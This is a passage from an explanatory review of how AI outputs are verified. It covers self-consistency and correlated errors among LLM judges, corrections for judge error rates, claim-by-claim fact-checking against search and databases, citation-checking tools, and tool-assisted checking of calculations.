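| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

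GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the weakest evidence that it was right. Knowing that it strongly agreed with itself would lower the estimated chance of an error only from 52% to 48%. For the mini model, the same information would lower it from 48% to 36%, and further if the model reasoned first.

The data are limited because participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than the mini model's but no more accurate. In a small test of newer models, with ten samples per question, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. So agreement can be a much better sign of accuracy for one model than for another from the same company.

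Some of the agreement may also come from where an answer appears among the options. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, but with only 48 questions, the margins of error overlap.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked why samples agree on wrong answers. They used a model's other runs to estimate how often it gives each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws at those rates. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong GPQA answers, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. For five newer open-weight models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. A model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most wrong agreement, and more samples would only confirm that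 tendency. The analysis doesn't explain where the tendency comes from.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats each time it is asked, which they call self-consistent errors. They sampled 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5 and one at temperature zero, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

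Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures disagreement between samples. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score on self-consistent errors is almost inevitable, since they contain no disagreement to detect. More importantly, methods based on token probabilities or the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors.

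Training models to reason at length seems to make their errors less frequent but harder to outvote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning stage on and off, keeping everything else about the model fixed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. But reasoning also cut the share of questions that the model got wrong at least about half the time, from 37% to 14% on average.

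Althoubi tested seven methods of weighting each vote by a measure of the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

Voting also has few errors to correct when a model is nearly always right. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from past law school admission tests. A vote over five samples corrected 18 of its first answers and turned no right answer wrong.

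Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples agree, and it used 60% fewer samples than a fixed 50 with the same error rate. Bahuguna's version stopped if at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed, and matched the accuracy of 64 votes with 63% to 71% as many samples. Both rules save money, but they still accept a wrong answer when the samples agree on it, and they accept it sooner.

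### Second opinions from other models

A different model may not make the same consistent mistakes as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also trained a detector on a second model's internal activations as it processed the first model's answer. Combining this detector with the one for the original model raised the score for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83, even though both detectors had been trained on a different set of questions.

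Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, compared the answers of two models directly. They first trained a neural network to extract as much as possible from one model's agreement with itself, and found that existing methods were already close to that ceiling. Adding a second model's answers raised the ceiling, even when the second model was weaker. To limit the cost, they consult it only in doubtful cases:

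1. Sample several answers from the first model and measure how much they disagree.
2. If disagreement is low, accept the answer. If it is high, flag the answer as a likely hallucination.
3. If disagreement is in between, sample answers from the second model and measure how much the two models disagree with each other.
4. Flag the answer if that disagreement exceeds a threshold.

This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it misses self-consistent errors. They produce almost no disagreement at step 1, so the system accepts them without checking them with the second model. A team that mainly worries about confident errors should also send some high-agreement answers to the second model.

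#### How independent are the judges?

Other evidence suggests that models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models.

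The 60% and 9.6% figures conflict less than they seem to because the two studies counted different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, used open-ended answers, and required the second model to repeat the error consistently. A second model will often catch an error because it knows the answer, but when it does not, it may well make the same mistake.

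Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For 1,000 items, Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would amount to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

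| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On the first task, Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. Even when all nine actual judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

A panel is still a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points. Finding the best judge requires labelled data, and the best judge may differ between tasks. Kohli also chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. On such items, a shared "error" may be a defensible reading that the human majority didn't choose.

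Shared errors may extend beyond language models from different companies to other kinds of judging systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between LLM judges and a separate class of commercial judging systems. Possible causes include over-literal reading, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not show which of these were responsible.

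#### Panels and strictness

Panels can do more about differences in strictness, because averaging several judges partly cancels them, whereas rerunning one judge doesn't change how strict it is. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), fixed differences between judges' scoring levels accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score under the default settings.

Suppose judges share no bias, but their strictness varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each judge's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging five runs of one randomly chosen judge gives an expected squared error of 1.5² + 1²/5 = 2.45. Averaging one run from each of five judges gives (1.5² + 1²)/5 = 0.65. If all the judges also score 1 point too high, both errors rise by 1, and adding more judges cannot remove that increase.

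#### Checking a model's own family

Whether a verifier helps also depends on whose answers it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They imagined a system that keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one, and defined

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

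If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, then 82% of accepted answers are correct (0.54 out of 0.66), a gain of 22 points. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked answers from other models in its family, and largest when it checked answers from other families. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Verifiers generally accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Training models to reason reduced the gain from self-checking but increased the gain from checking other families' answers.

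Some of this difference has causes other than favouritism. A strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement than those of weaker models in other families. Strong reasoning models also check themselves while they work, so a further check by the same model may only repeat work already done. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

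Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is often easier than solving one, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it. If neither the model nor the verifier has learned the fact, another check from memory adds little.

### Correcting an average with labelled answers

If people label a sample of answers as correct or incorrect, the verifier's error rates on that sample can correct its overall pass rate. Statisticians call the true positive rate (correct answers accepted) sensitivity, and the true negative rate (incorrect answers rejected) specificity. The accepted answers include correct ones and missed errors, so

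observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This result about using an imperfect test to measure how common a condition is goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, using a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as an example. If such a judge accepts 62% of answers, the true rate is (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.32/0.6, or about 53%.

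The same judge overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would appear to score 48%, and one with 90% would appear to score 84%, so the raw scores would show a gap of 36 points instead of 60.

The correction is only as precise as the estimated error rates. With 100 answers labelled correct and 100 labelled incorrect, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 62% in the first example, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of other answers. Only more labelled answers would narrow that interval.

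The judge's error rates must also hold for the answers being tested. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring them on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.7 for model A but only 0.5 for model B, perhaps because B's mistakes are more persuasive. If the judge accepts 62% of B's answers, B's true accuracy is 30%, but correcting with A's error rates gives 53%.

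This is worse for weak judges because the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is smaller for them, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, Fiedler estimated the denominator at 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the correct direction.

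An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine the estimate. In its simplest form, it takes the share of correct answers in the labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full set and on that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed better when the judge was weak, but it needs labels for each model. Lee and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can be biased if the mix of answers in the labelled sample differs from the mix in the full set. The older formula still works when the mixes differ, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

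None of these methods corrects individual verdicts. Suppose the judge in the first example marks 1,000 answers. It accepts 620, of which about 480 are correct and 140 are wrong. It rejects 380, of which about 53 are correct. The correction gives the total number of correct answers, about 533, but doesn't show which accepted answers are the 140 wrong ones. Each accepted answer has an estimated 77% chance of being correct, and each rejected one has a 14% chance. Since one figure is above 50% and the other below, the best guess for every answer is still the judge's original verdict. A company comparing two models may need only the corrected average, but it doesn't help a student whose correct answer was rejected.

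## How are factual claims checked against search results and databases?

A grounded verifier usually splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Language models still do most of these steps, so using a search engine or database removes only some of the chances to hallucinate. An exact lookup can establish whether a record exists or what value it holds, but deciding whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source, which a model usually does.

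### From an answer to a list of claims

Suppose a model writes this about Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the one in Chemistry in 1910. She became the first woman to hold a professorship at the University of Paris, where she gave her first lecture in a borrowed coat. Her life should inspire us all.

The verifier first splits the text, because one sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The Curie answer yields six claims:

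1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903.
4. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910.
5. Marie Curie was the first woman to hold a professorship at the University of Paris.
6. Marie Curie gave her first lecture there in a borrowed coat.

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It can be split into one claim per state, but also further, into claims such as "California exists".

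Each claim also has to make sense alone, since the verifier looks it up without the surrounding text. This takes more than replacing "she" with a name. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence describes a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may turn up Smith's opposition to regulating AI, and the verifier may then reject a true sentence. Missing context can also produce the right label from the wrong evidence. If a claim about a political adviser who shaped immigration policy is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a building architect named Miller would appear to confirm it.

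Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, has a model put any context it inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see what the model added. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify leaves out the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking claims the writer never made, but it also leaves more of the answer unchecked.

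The verifier then drops statements that no evidence could confirm, such as "Her life should inspire us all". Early systems often skipped this step. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), FActScore and the later SAFE tried to verify every claim, while VeriScore kept only the verifiable ones. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that treating everything as checkable can unfairly penalise an answer for its examples and hypotheticals. People also find it hard to tell which statements can be checked. When three annotators marked which sentences in a set of chatbot answers contained factual claims, Metropolitansky and Larson measured agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of only 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

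### Finding the evidence and labelling the claim

A developer may choose the source in advance, for example by allowing only Wikipedia, or let a model choose it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model identifies the subject of a question and searches trusted archives for that field, such as medical or legal databases. The model searches the open web only if the archives yield nothing useful.

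*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) has a model turn the claim into questions and then write a separate web query for each one, because the questions were often too long to search well. The model reads the top five pages for each query and may answer the question, save a page as relevant, or reject the page.

Finally, a model compares the claim with the evidence and labels the claim. Some systems use only two labels, supported and not supported. Putta and colleagues use four: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The difference between refuted and not enough evidence matters for the Curie answer. Claim 4 is refuted because any good biography dates the chemistry prize to 1911. If no source mentions a coat, claim 6 is labeled not enough evidence.

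| Step | What usually does it | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | Language model | Leaves out the borrowed coat |
| Make each claim clear on its own | Language model | Takes "there" to mean Warsaw |
| Drop what cannot be checked | Language model | Drops a factual claim as opinion |
| Choose a source | Developer's rule or language model | Picks a legal archive for a medical claim |
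| Write the query | Language model, or a rule such as "search for the title" | Searches for Curie's daughter, who also won a chemistry prize |
| Run the query | Search engine or database | Returns an irrelevant page |
| Read the evidence and label the claim | Language model | Overlooks the date on the page |
| Combine the labels | Arithmetic | None, once someone has chosen the formula |

Every model call in the table can hallucinate or vary between runs, and small error rates add up. If a claim passes through five model calls and each has an independent 2% chance of making the result wrong, about 10% of claims get a wrong result.

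Changing only the model that assigns the final label can make a large difference to accuracy. Putta and colleagues tested their system with several such models on 500 claims that fact-checking organisations had already judged. Qwen2.5-7B matched the fact-checkers' label on 28.0% of the claims and GPT-4o on 39.6%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on labelled examples from the same dataset reached 62.6%. Some of that gain may come from learning how these fact-checkers use the four labels, rather than from reading evidence better.

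### Six claims, two scores

Min and colleagues define the score of an answer as

score = number of supported claims / number of claims

In the Curie answer, the evidence supports four of the six claims, contradicts one and doesn't cover the other. If the verifier counts this "not found" claim as wrong, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. If it leaves the claim out, the score is 4/5, or 0.80.

Which version is better depends on how much the source could be expected to contain. Biographers have covered Curie's life so thoroughly that a coat none of them mentions is probably an invention, but for a little-known engineer, a missing detail would be weak evidence of one. A single percentage is hard to compare with others if the report doesn't state this choice, so the safest practice is to publish the three counts.

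How the model splits the answer into claims also affects the score. If it keeps Curie's birthplace and birth year together as one claim, three of the five claims are supported, and the two scores become 0.60 and 0.75, even though the answer and the evidence are the same. Changing a single label has a similar effect. With the original six claims, if the search in one run returns a page that mentions the coat, the score rises to 5/6, or 0.83. Scores for single short answers are coarse because they depend on so few claims.

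The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong Nobel year counts no more than a wrong detail about clothing. And it measures only precision, so an answer consisting only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" gets a perfect score.

### FActScore, FacTool and SAFE

FActScore established the basic method in 2023. Min and colleagues had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators checked each claim against English Wikipedia. They measured whether the chosen source supported a claim, not whether the claim was true in general. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, excluding requests it declined, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. An automated version of the check came within 2% of the human scores. That comparison used each system's average score, where wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out, so individual labels may have been less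 accurate.

The "not supported" label covered both claims that Wikipedia contradicted and claims it didn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI with this label. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. They inferred that another 7 were wrong because the relevant page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. Three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page, though one of these facts was on a different Wikipedia page.

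*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other kinds of output, using Google for general facts, a Python interpreter for code and arithmetic, and Google Scholar for citations. To check a citation, it searched for the title and retrieved the paper's authors and year. This check relied on a real paper being the first result.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google and ran five searches per claim. The wider source may not have mattered much for the well-documented topics it was tested on. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money, and its counts of supported and unsupported claims still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. But correlated counts don't show that the two versions labelled the same claims in the same way.

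Later work has mostly tried to make the procedure cheaper. VeriFastScore uses one small model, trained to extract and label all the claims in roughly a single pass after the evidence has been retrieved. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another system, FaStFact, that skips the search for claims on which the model is confident. This saves money, but claims that the model is confident about and gets wrong can go unchecked.

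### HalluHard: does the source exist, and does it say this?

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding check for answers that cite sources. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require a citation for every factual claim.

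For the first three subjects, the verifier works as follows:

1. A model extracts claims that have both a cited source and some content attributed to it. The benchmark samples five claims from each answer.
2. A model writes a search query and receives five results. It then decides whether the evidence is sufficient or whether to refine the query and search again, up to five times.
3. At each search, the software downloads up to two web pages and one PDF and extracts their full text.
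4. The software cuts the text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
5. A model decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it fully supports the claim.
6. If the model can't decide, the case goes to another model that can browse the web for itself.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test in step 5. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, with correct bibliographic details. But it wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when, according to the paper, their answers must not change over time. Checking only the reference would have missed this error.

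On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, failed the source test on 38.6% of claims without web search and 7.0% with it. With search, its failure rate on the content test fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search removed most of the invented references, and the remaining errors were mainly real sources that did not support the claims. These failure rates are for questions that the researchers chose to be hard, often about obscure papers, and they include true claims with the wrong citation.

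#### Agreement and cost

Two postgraduate students checked the roughly 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each automatic judge agreed with the labels the students settled on, and how often the students had agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's verifier | 97.0% | 87.9% |
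| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's verifier did best of the three automatic judges at deciding whether a source supports a claim, but so few claims were tested that it led the OpenAI model by only about four claims and SAFE by about seven. SAFE reads only the short snippets on a search results page, so it can miss supporting text. In one case, it rejected a claim about how certain hypothetical particles could affect a rare decay because the snippets showed only a general review, although the cited physics review discussed exactly that effect. Fan and colleagues attribute about half of the cases where HalluHard's verifier was right and SAFE was wrong to missing text of this kind.

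The other half came from differences in strictness. HalluHard's verifier once rejected a reference because the article ran to page 645 and the citation ended at 644. It also rejected a fair paraphrase of a psychology book because the sample questions for a physics class were not in the book. The two students disagreed for much the same reason, since one wanted the claim's wording to appear in the source and the other accepted the same idea in different words. More searching can't resolve these disagreements, because they are about how closely a claim must match its source.

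In a second test, a human annotator reviewed 100 verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on whether the source existed and 86% on whether it supported the claim. The annotator judged the verifier's decisions instead of labelling the claims from scratch, which may have raised the agreement.

The searches for ten answers cost about $0.11, or less than a tenth of a cent per claim. With fees for the judge model, GPT-5-mini, the total was about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model with web search, and the running time was similar. The students needed about 10 hours for the same ten answers.

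HalluHard's rules also have a version of the "not found" problem. The judge is instructed to count a citation as a hallucination if it can't find the source, but not if a technical fault, such as a blocked page, prevents it from looking. This distinction is reasonable, but it means a claim's label can depend on whether a website was working when the judge checked it.

### Open web or closed database?

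The open web covers almost any subject and is often up to date, but its pages vary in quality and change without notice. A closed database has a known scope and known editors, and anyone with the same copy can repeat the check, but it contains nothing outside that scope.

Few tests fairly compare a fixed store of evidence with live web search. On the fact-checking claims that Putta and colleagues used, the two systems with a fixed store reached 75.2% and 72.4% accuracy, while the two that searched the live web reached 62.6% and 41.5%. But the dataset's creators filled the store by running web searches on those same claims and saved about 1,000 pieces of evidence for each one, and nobody would have such a store for a new claim. The systems also used different models, so the gap is weak evidence about which source is better.

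Searching for a page that discusses a subject is different from looking up a specific record. If a verifier searches the web for claim 4 in the Curie answer, it gets pages about Curie, and a model has to find the right date in them. Querying a table of Nobel laureates for the 1910 chemistry winner returns Otto Wallach. No model has to interpret a passage, and the same query on the same table gives the same answer every time.

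#### Tables and knowledge graphs

Companies keep much of their data in relational databases, which a model can search using the query language SQL. To check the claim "sales rose 12% in 2025", the model can write a query that adds up sales for 2024 and 2025, and the database does the arithmetic exactly. The model can still write the wrong query. If it adds up orders when the claim was about paid invoices, the totals will be exact but won't test the claim. A query is still better than a verdict from memory, because an accountant can read it, correct it once and reuse it.

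A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). To check a claim, the verifier has to match the name in it to the right entry and the verb to the right relation. A language model often does this matching, and the lookup that follows is exact.

A missing record is harder to interpret, so the person who sets up the check has to decide for each relation whether "no record" means "false" or "unknown". The list of Nobel laureates is complete, so a person who isn't on it did not win. But a knowledge graph's list of places where a scientist lectured is almost certainly incomplete, so the scientist may have lectured in a city that isn't on it.

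#### Medical and technical references

For checking a claim about a drug's maximum dose, the current prescribing information is better evidence than web search results, which may include an old leaflet or a forum post. A lookup by drug name and date can retrieve the right document. But a paragraph elsewhere in that document may determine whether the stated maximum applies to a patient with kidney disease, so a person or model still has to read the document.

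An exact lookup can settle many facts about software. Programmers publish reusable code as packages in public registries, so a lookup can show whether a package such as "pandas-pro", a made-up example from Fan and colleagues, is registered. Functions are harder to check this way because an answer may define its own, which a search would wrongly report as non-existent. For their programming questions, Fan and colleagues therefore gave the judge the whole answer instead of looking up each function separately.

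In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a judge decide when a technical claim about code needs a web search. They first examined 1,069 mistakes by older judges. Among the mistakes caused by not checking a claim against documentation or other evidence, 85.4% were missed errors, so judges that can't look up a claim tend to accept it if it sounds plausible.

### Checking citations

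Citations are the best-studied case of database lookup. Many have an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code for a publication. Public indexes such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex list the titles, authors and years of much of the scientific literature.

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteCheck*, combined these indexes with a language model. Their system first splits a citation into fields, using fixed rules where possible and a model where the rules fail. It then searches arXiv (an archive of preprints) and the three indexes, and falls back on a web search if none has a good match. To compare titles, it calculates

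similarity = 100 × (1 − *d* / *L*)

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer one. "Attention Is All You Need" and "Attention Is All We Need" differ by 3 changes in 25 characters, so they are 88% similar. A high similarity therefore can't prove that two titles belong to the same paper. The system passes the closest record to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compares all the fields and gives a score from 0 to 10. Fixed thresholds turn the score into one of three labels: exact, minor error, or invented.

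For the test, the researchers took 982 real physics citations, left 356 unchanged, and had GPT-4o-mini introduce small errors into 300 and replace 326 with non-existent papers. They set the thresholds on 190 citations and tested on the other 792:

| Method (all with Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 70.1% |
| Model with web search | 81.6% |
| Model with web search and 27 worked examples | 83.2% |
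| Full system | 88.9% |
| Full system without the web search | 82.9% |

Without its web search (last row), the system relies on the scholarly indexes and is about as accurate as the model with ordinary web search. The gain seems to come from combining the indexes with web search, along with the thresholds and a second model call that reviews suspicious matches. Khajavi and colleagues warn against crediting the databases alone.

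Invented papers were easy to detect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 98.3 out of 100. Small errors were harder to detect, with a score of 81.7, because the system has to tell a wrong author from an acceptable abbreviation. The invented papers may have been unusually easy to detect because the instructions for producing them required a made-up name in every title. They also took the longest to search for, averaging 13 seconds compared with 6 for correct citations, because the system tries every source before stopping.

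#### False alarms on real references

Tools do much worse on references from actual documents. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, checked 104 references by hand and ran five free tools on them:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
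| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most conservative tool flagged 28% of the valid references. Many of the problems arose when a tool misread a reference in a PDF or the index did not contain the work.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly text-extraction errors can distort a citation check. The first version of the study reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to any publication. İlter withdrew that figure in November 2026. The software had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the words that followed, so the lookups failed. When İlter took the references from the surveys' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated. At least 652 of the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms were real works, and none of the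 939 was among the 13 fabricated ones.

When fabrication is this rare, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Suppose 14 of 10,000 references are invented and a tool performs as Hallucinator did in Badalova and Mayr's test. It would catch about 12 of the 14 and wrongly flag about 3,900 sound references. This estimate is rough because the test was small and its problem references included real papers with wrong details. Even so, a flag from such a tool justifies checking the reference but isn't enough to accuse the person who cited it.

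In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of papers, first in a joint index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1%, and later in Google Scholar. Some references failed to match even before language models became widespread, so they corrected for false alarms by counting only the failures above that earlier rate. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Like the corrections for a judge's error rates, this method gives a total but doesn't identify the individual cases.

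#### When the identifier is right and the reference is wrong

A working DOI shows that a record exists, but not that the citation describes it correctly. Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter found mixed real and invented details, and two of those nine carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. One of the two cited the well-known Self-Refine paper with a false author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A tool that checked only whether the identifier worked would have accepted that citation.

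In İlter's audit, comparing the authors as well flagged only two of the nine. For five others, the search never found the real paper because the title had been altered, so there were no authors to compare. İlter identified them by reading the entries, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts for review.

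## How are code, calculations, proofs and agents' actions checked by running or inspecting something?

Running a program can settle questions that no database covers, such as whether two formulas are equal, whether a function crashes or whether an agent saved a file. The program gives an exact answer, but only to a narrow question. A language model usually chooses that question and interprets the answer, so it can still make a mistake before or after the program runs.

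| Subject of the check | What the tool settles | What a model or a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The value of each expression | Which expressions to compare, and how close is close enough |
| Code | What the program does on certain inputs | Which inputs to try, and whether the behaviour is a fault |
| Agent's actions | The final state of files, settings and records | Which parts of that state matter for the task |
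| Proof | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | Whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in words |

### Calculations

Even with a reference answer, a verifier often has to calculate, because the same value can be written in many forms. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) collected about 63,000 cases in which three models, each asked three times, did not all agree on whether an answer matched the reference. A language model then sorted the mistakes into 15 types. Wrong calculations were the largest group, at 25%. Another 6% came from a faulty question or reference answer, which a calculator can't fix.

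Their verifier is a small model with 4 billion parameters and two tools, a Python interpreter and a unit converter. A check goes as follows:

1. The model reads the question, the answer and the reference answer, and decides whether it needs a tool.
2. If it does, it writes a short program or a conversion request.
3. An isolated computer environment (a sandbox) runs the request and returns the result.
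4. The model reads the result and gives its verdict.

One question asks how long a block takes to slide down a moving wedge. The answer being checked is 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds, and the reference answer is √(1604(2 + √3)/505). The verifier can compare them in Python without solving the physics problem or simplifying either expression. The first comes to 4.887 and the second to 3.443, so the answer being checked is wrong.

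Formulas with variables are harder to compare. The model is prompted to work through the algebra and, if the answer is still unclear, to test both formulas at several points. One mismatch proves that the formulas differ, but different formulas can still match at a few points, as *x*² and *x*³ do at 0 and 1.

Someone also has to choose the tolerance. Under the prompt's rule, two answers match if they agree after rounding to two decimal places, so 2.909 matches 32/11. This works for numbers of that size, but 0.001 and 0.004 both round to 0.00, even though one is four times the other. A relative tolerance, such as "within 1% of the reference", avoids this problem.

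A tool can also give the right result for the wrong input. In one unit-conversion example, the answer was −7.00 kJ/mol and the reference was 5.48 × 10²² eV/mol. The model dropped the minus sign and asked the tool to convert 7.0. The tool correctly returned 4.37 × 10²², and the model rejected the answer because this was too far from the reference. That verdict was right, but if the reference had been 4.37 × 10²², the same mistake could have led the model to accept an answer with the wrong sign.

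Feng and colleagues had to train the model to use its tools well. It first imitated successful examples, after which 76.9% of its verdicts in cases with a tool call were correct. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and a reward favours the better ones:

| | Used a tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

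This raised accuracy in cases with a tool call to 90.0%. The bonus could also encourage unnecessary tool calls, since a right verdict earns more with a tool even when the answer is obvious. The final model was still brief, averaging 95 tokens per verdict compared with 870 for the model it started from. It was also more accurate on three tests of answer checking:

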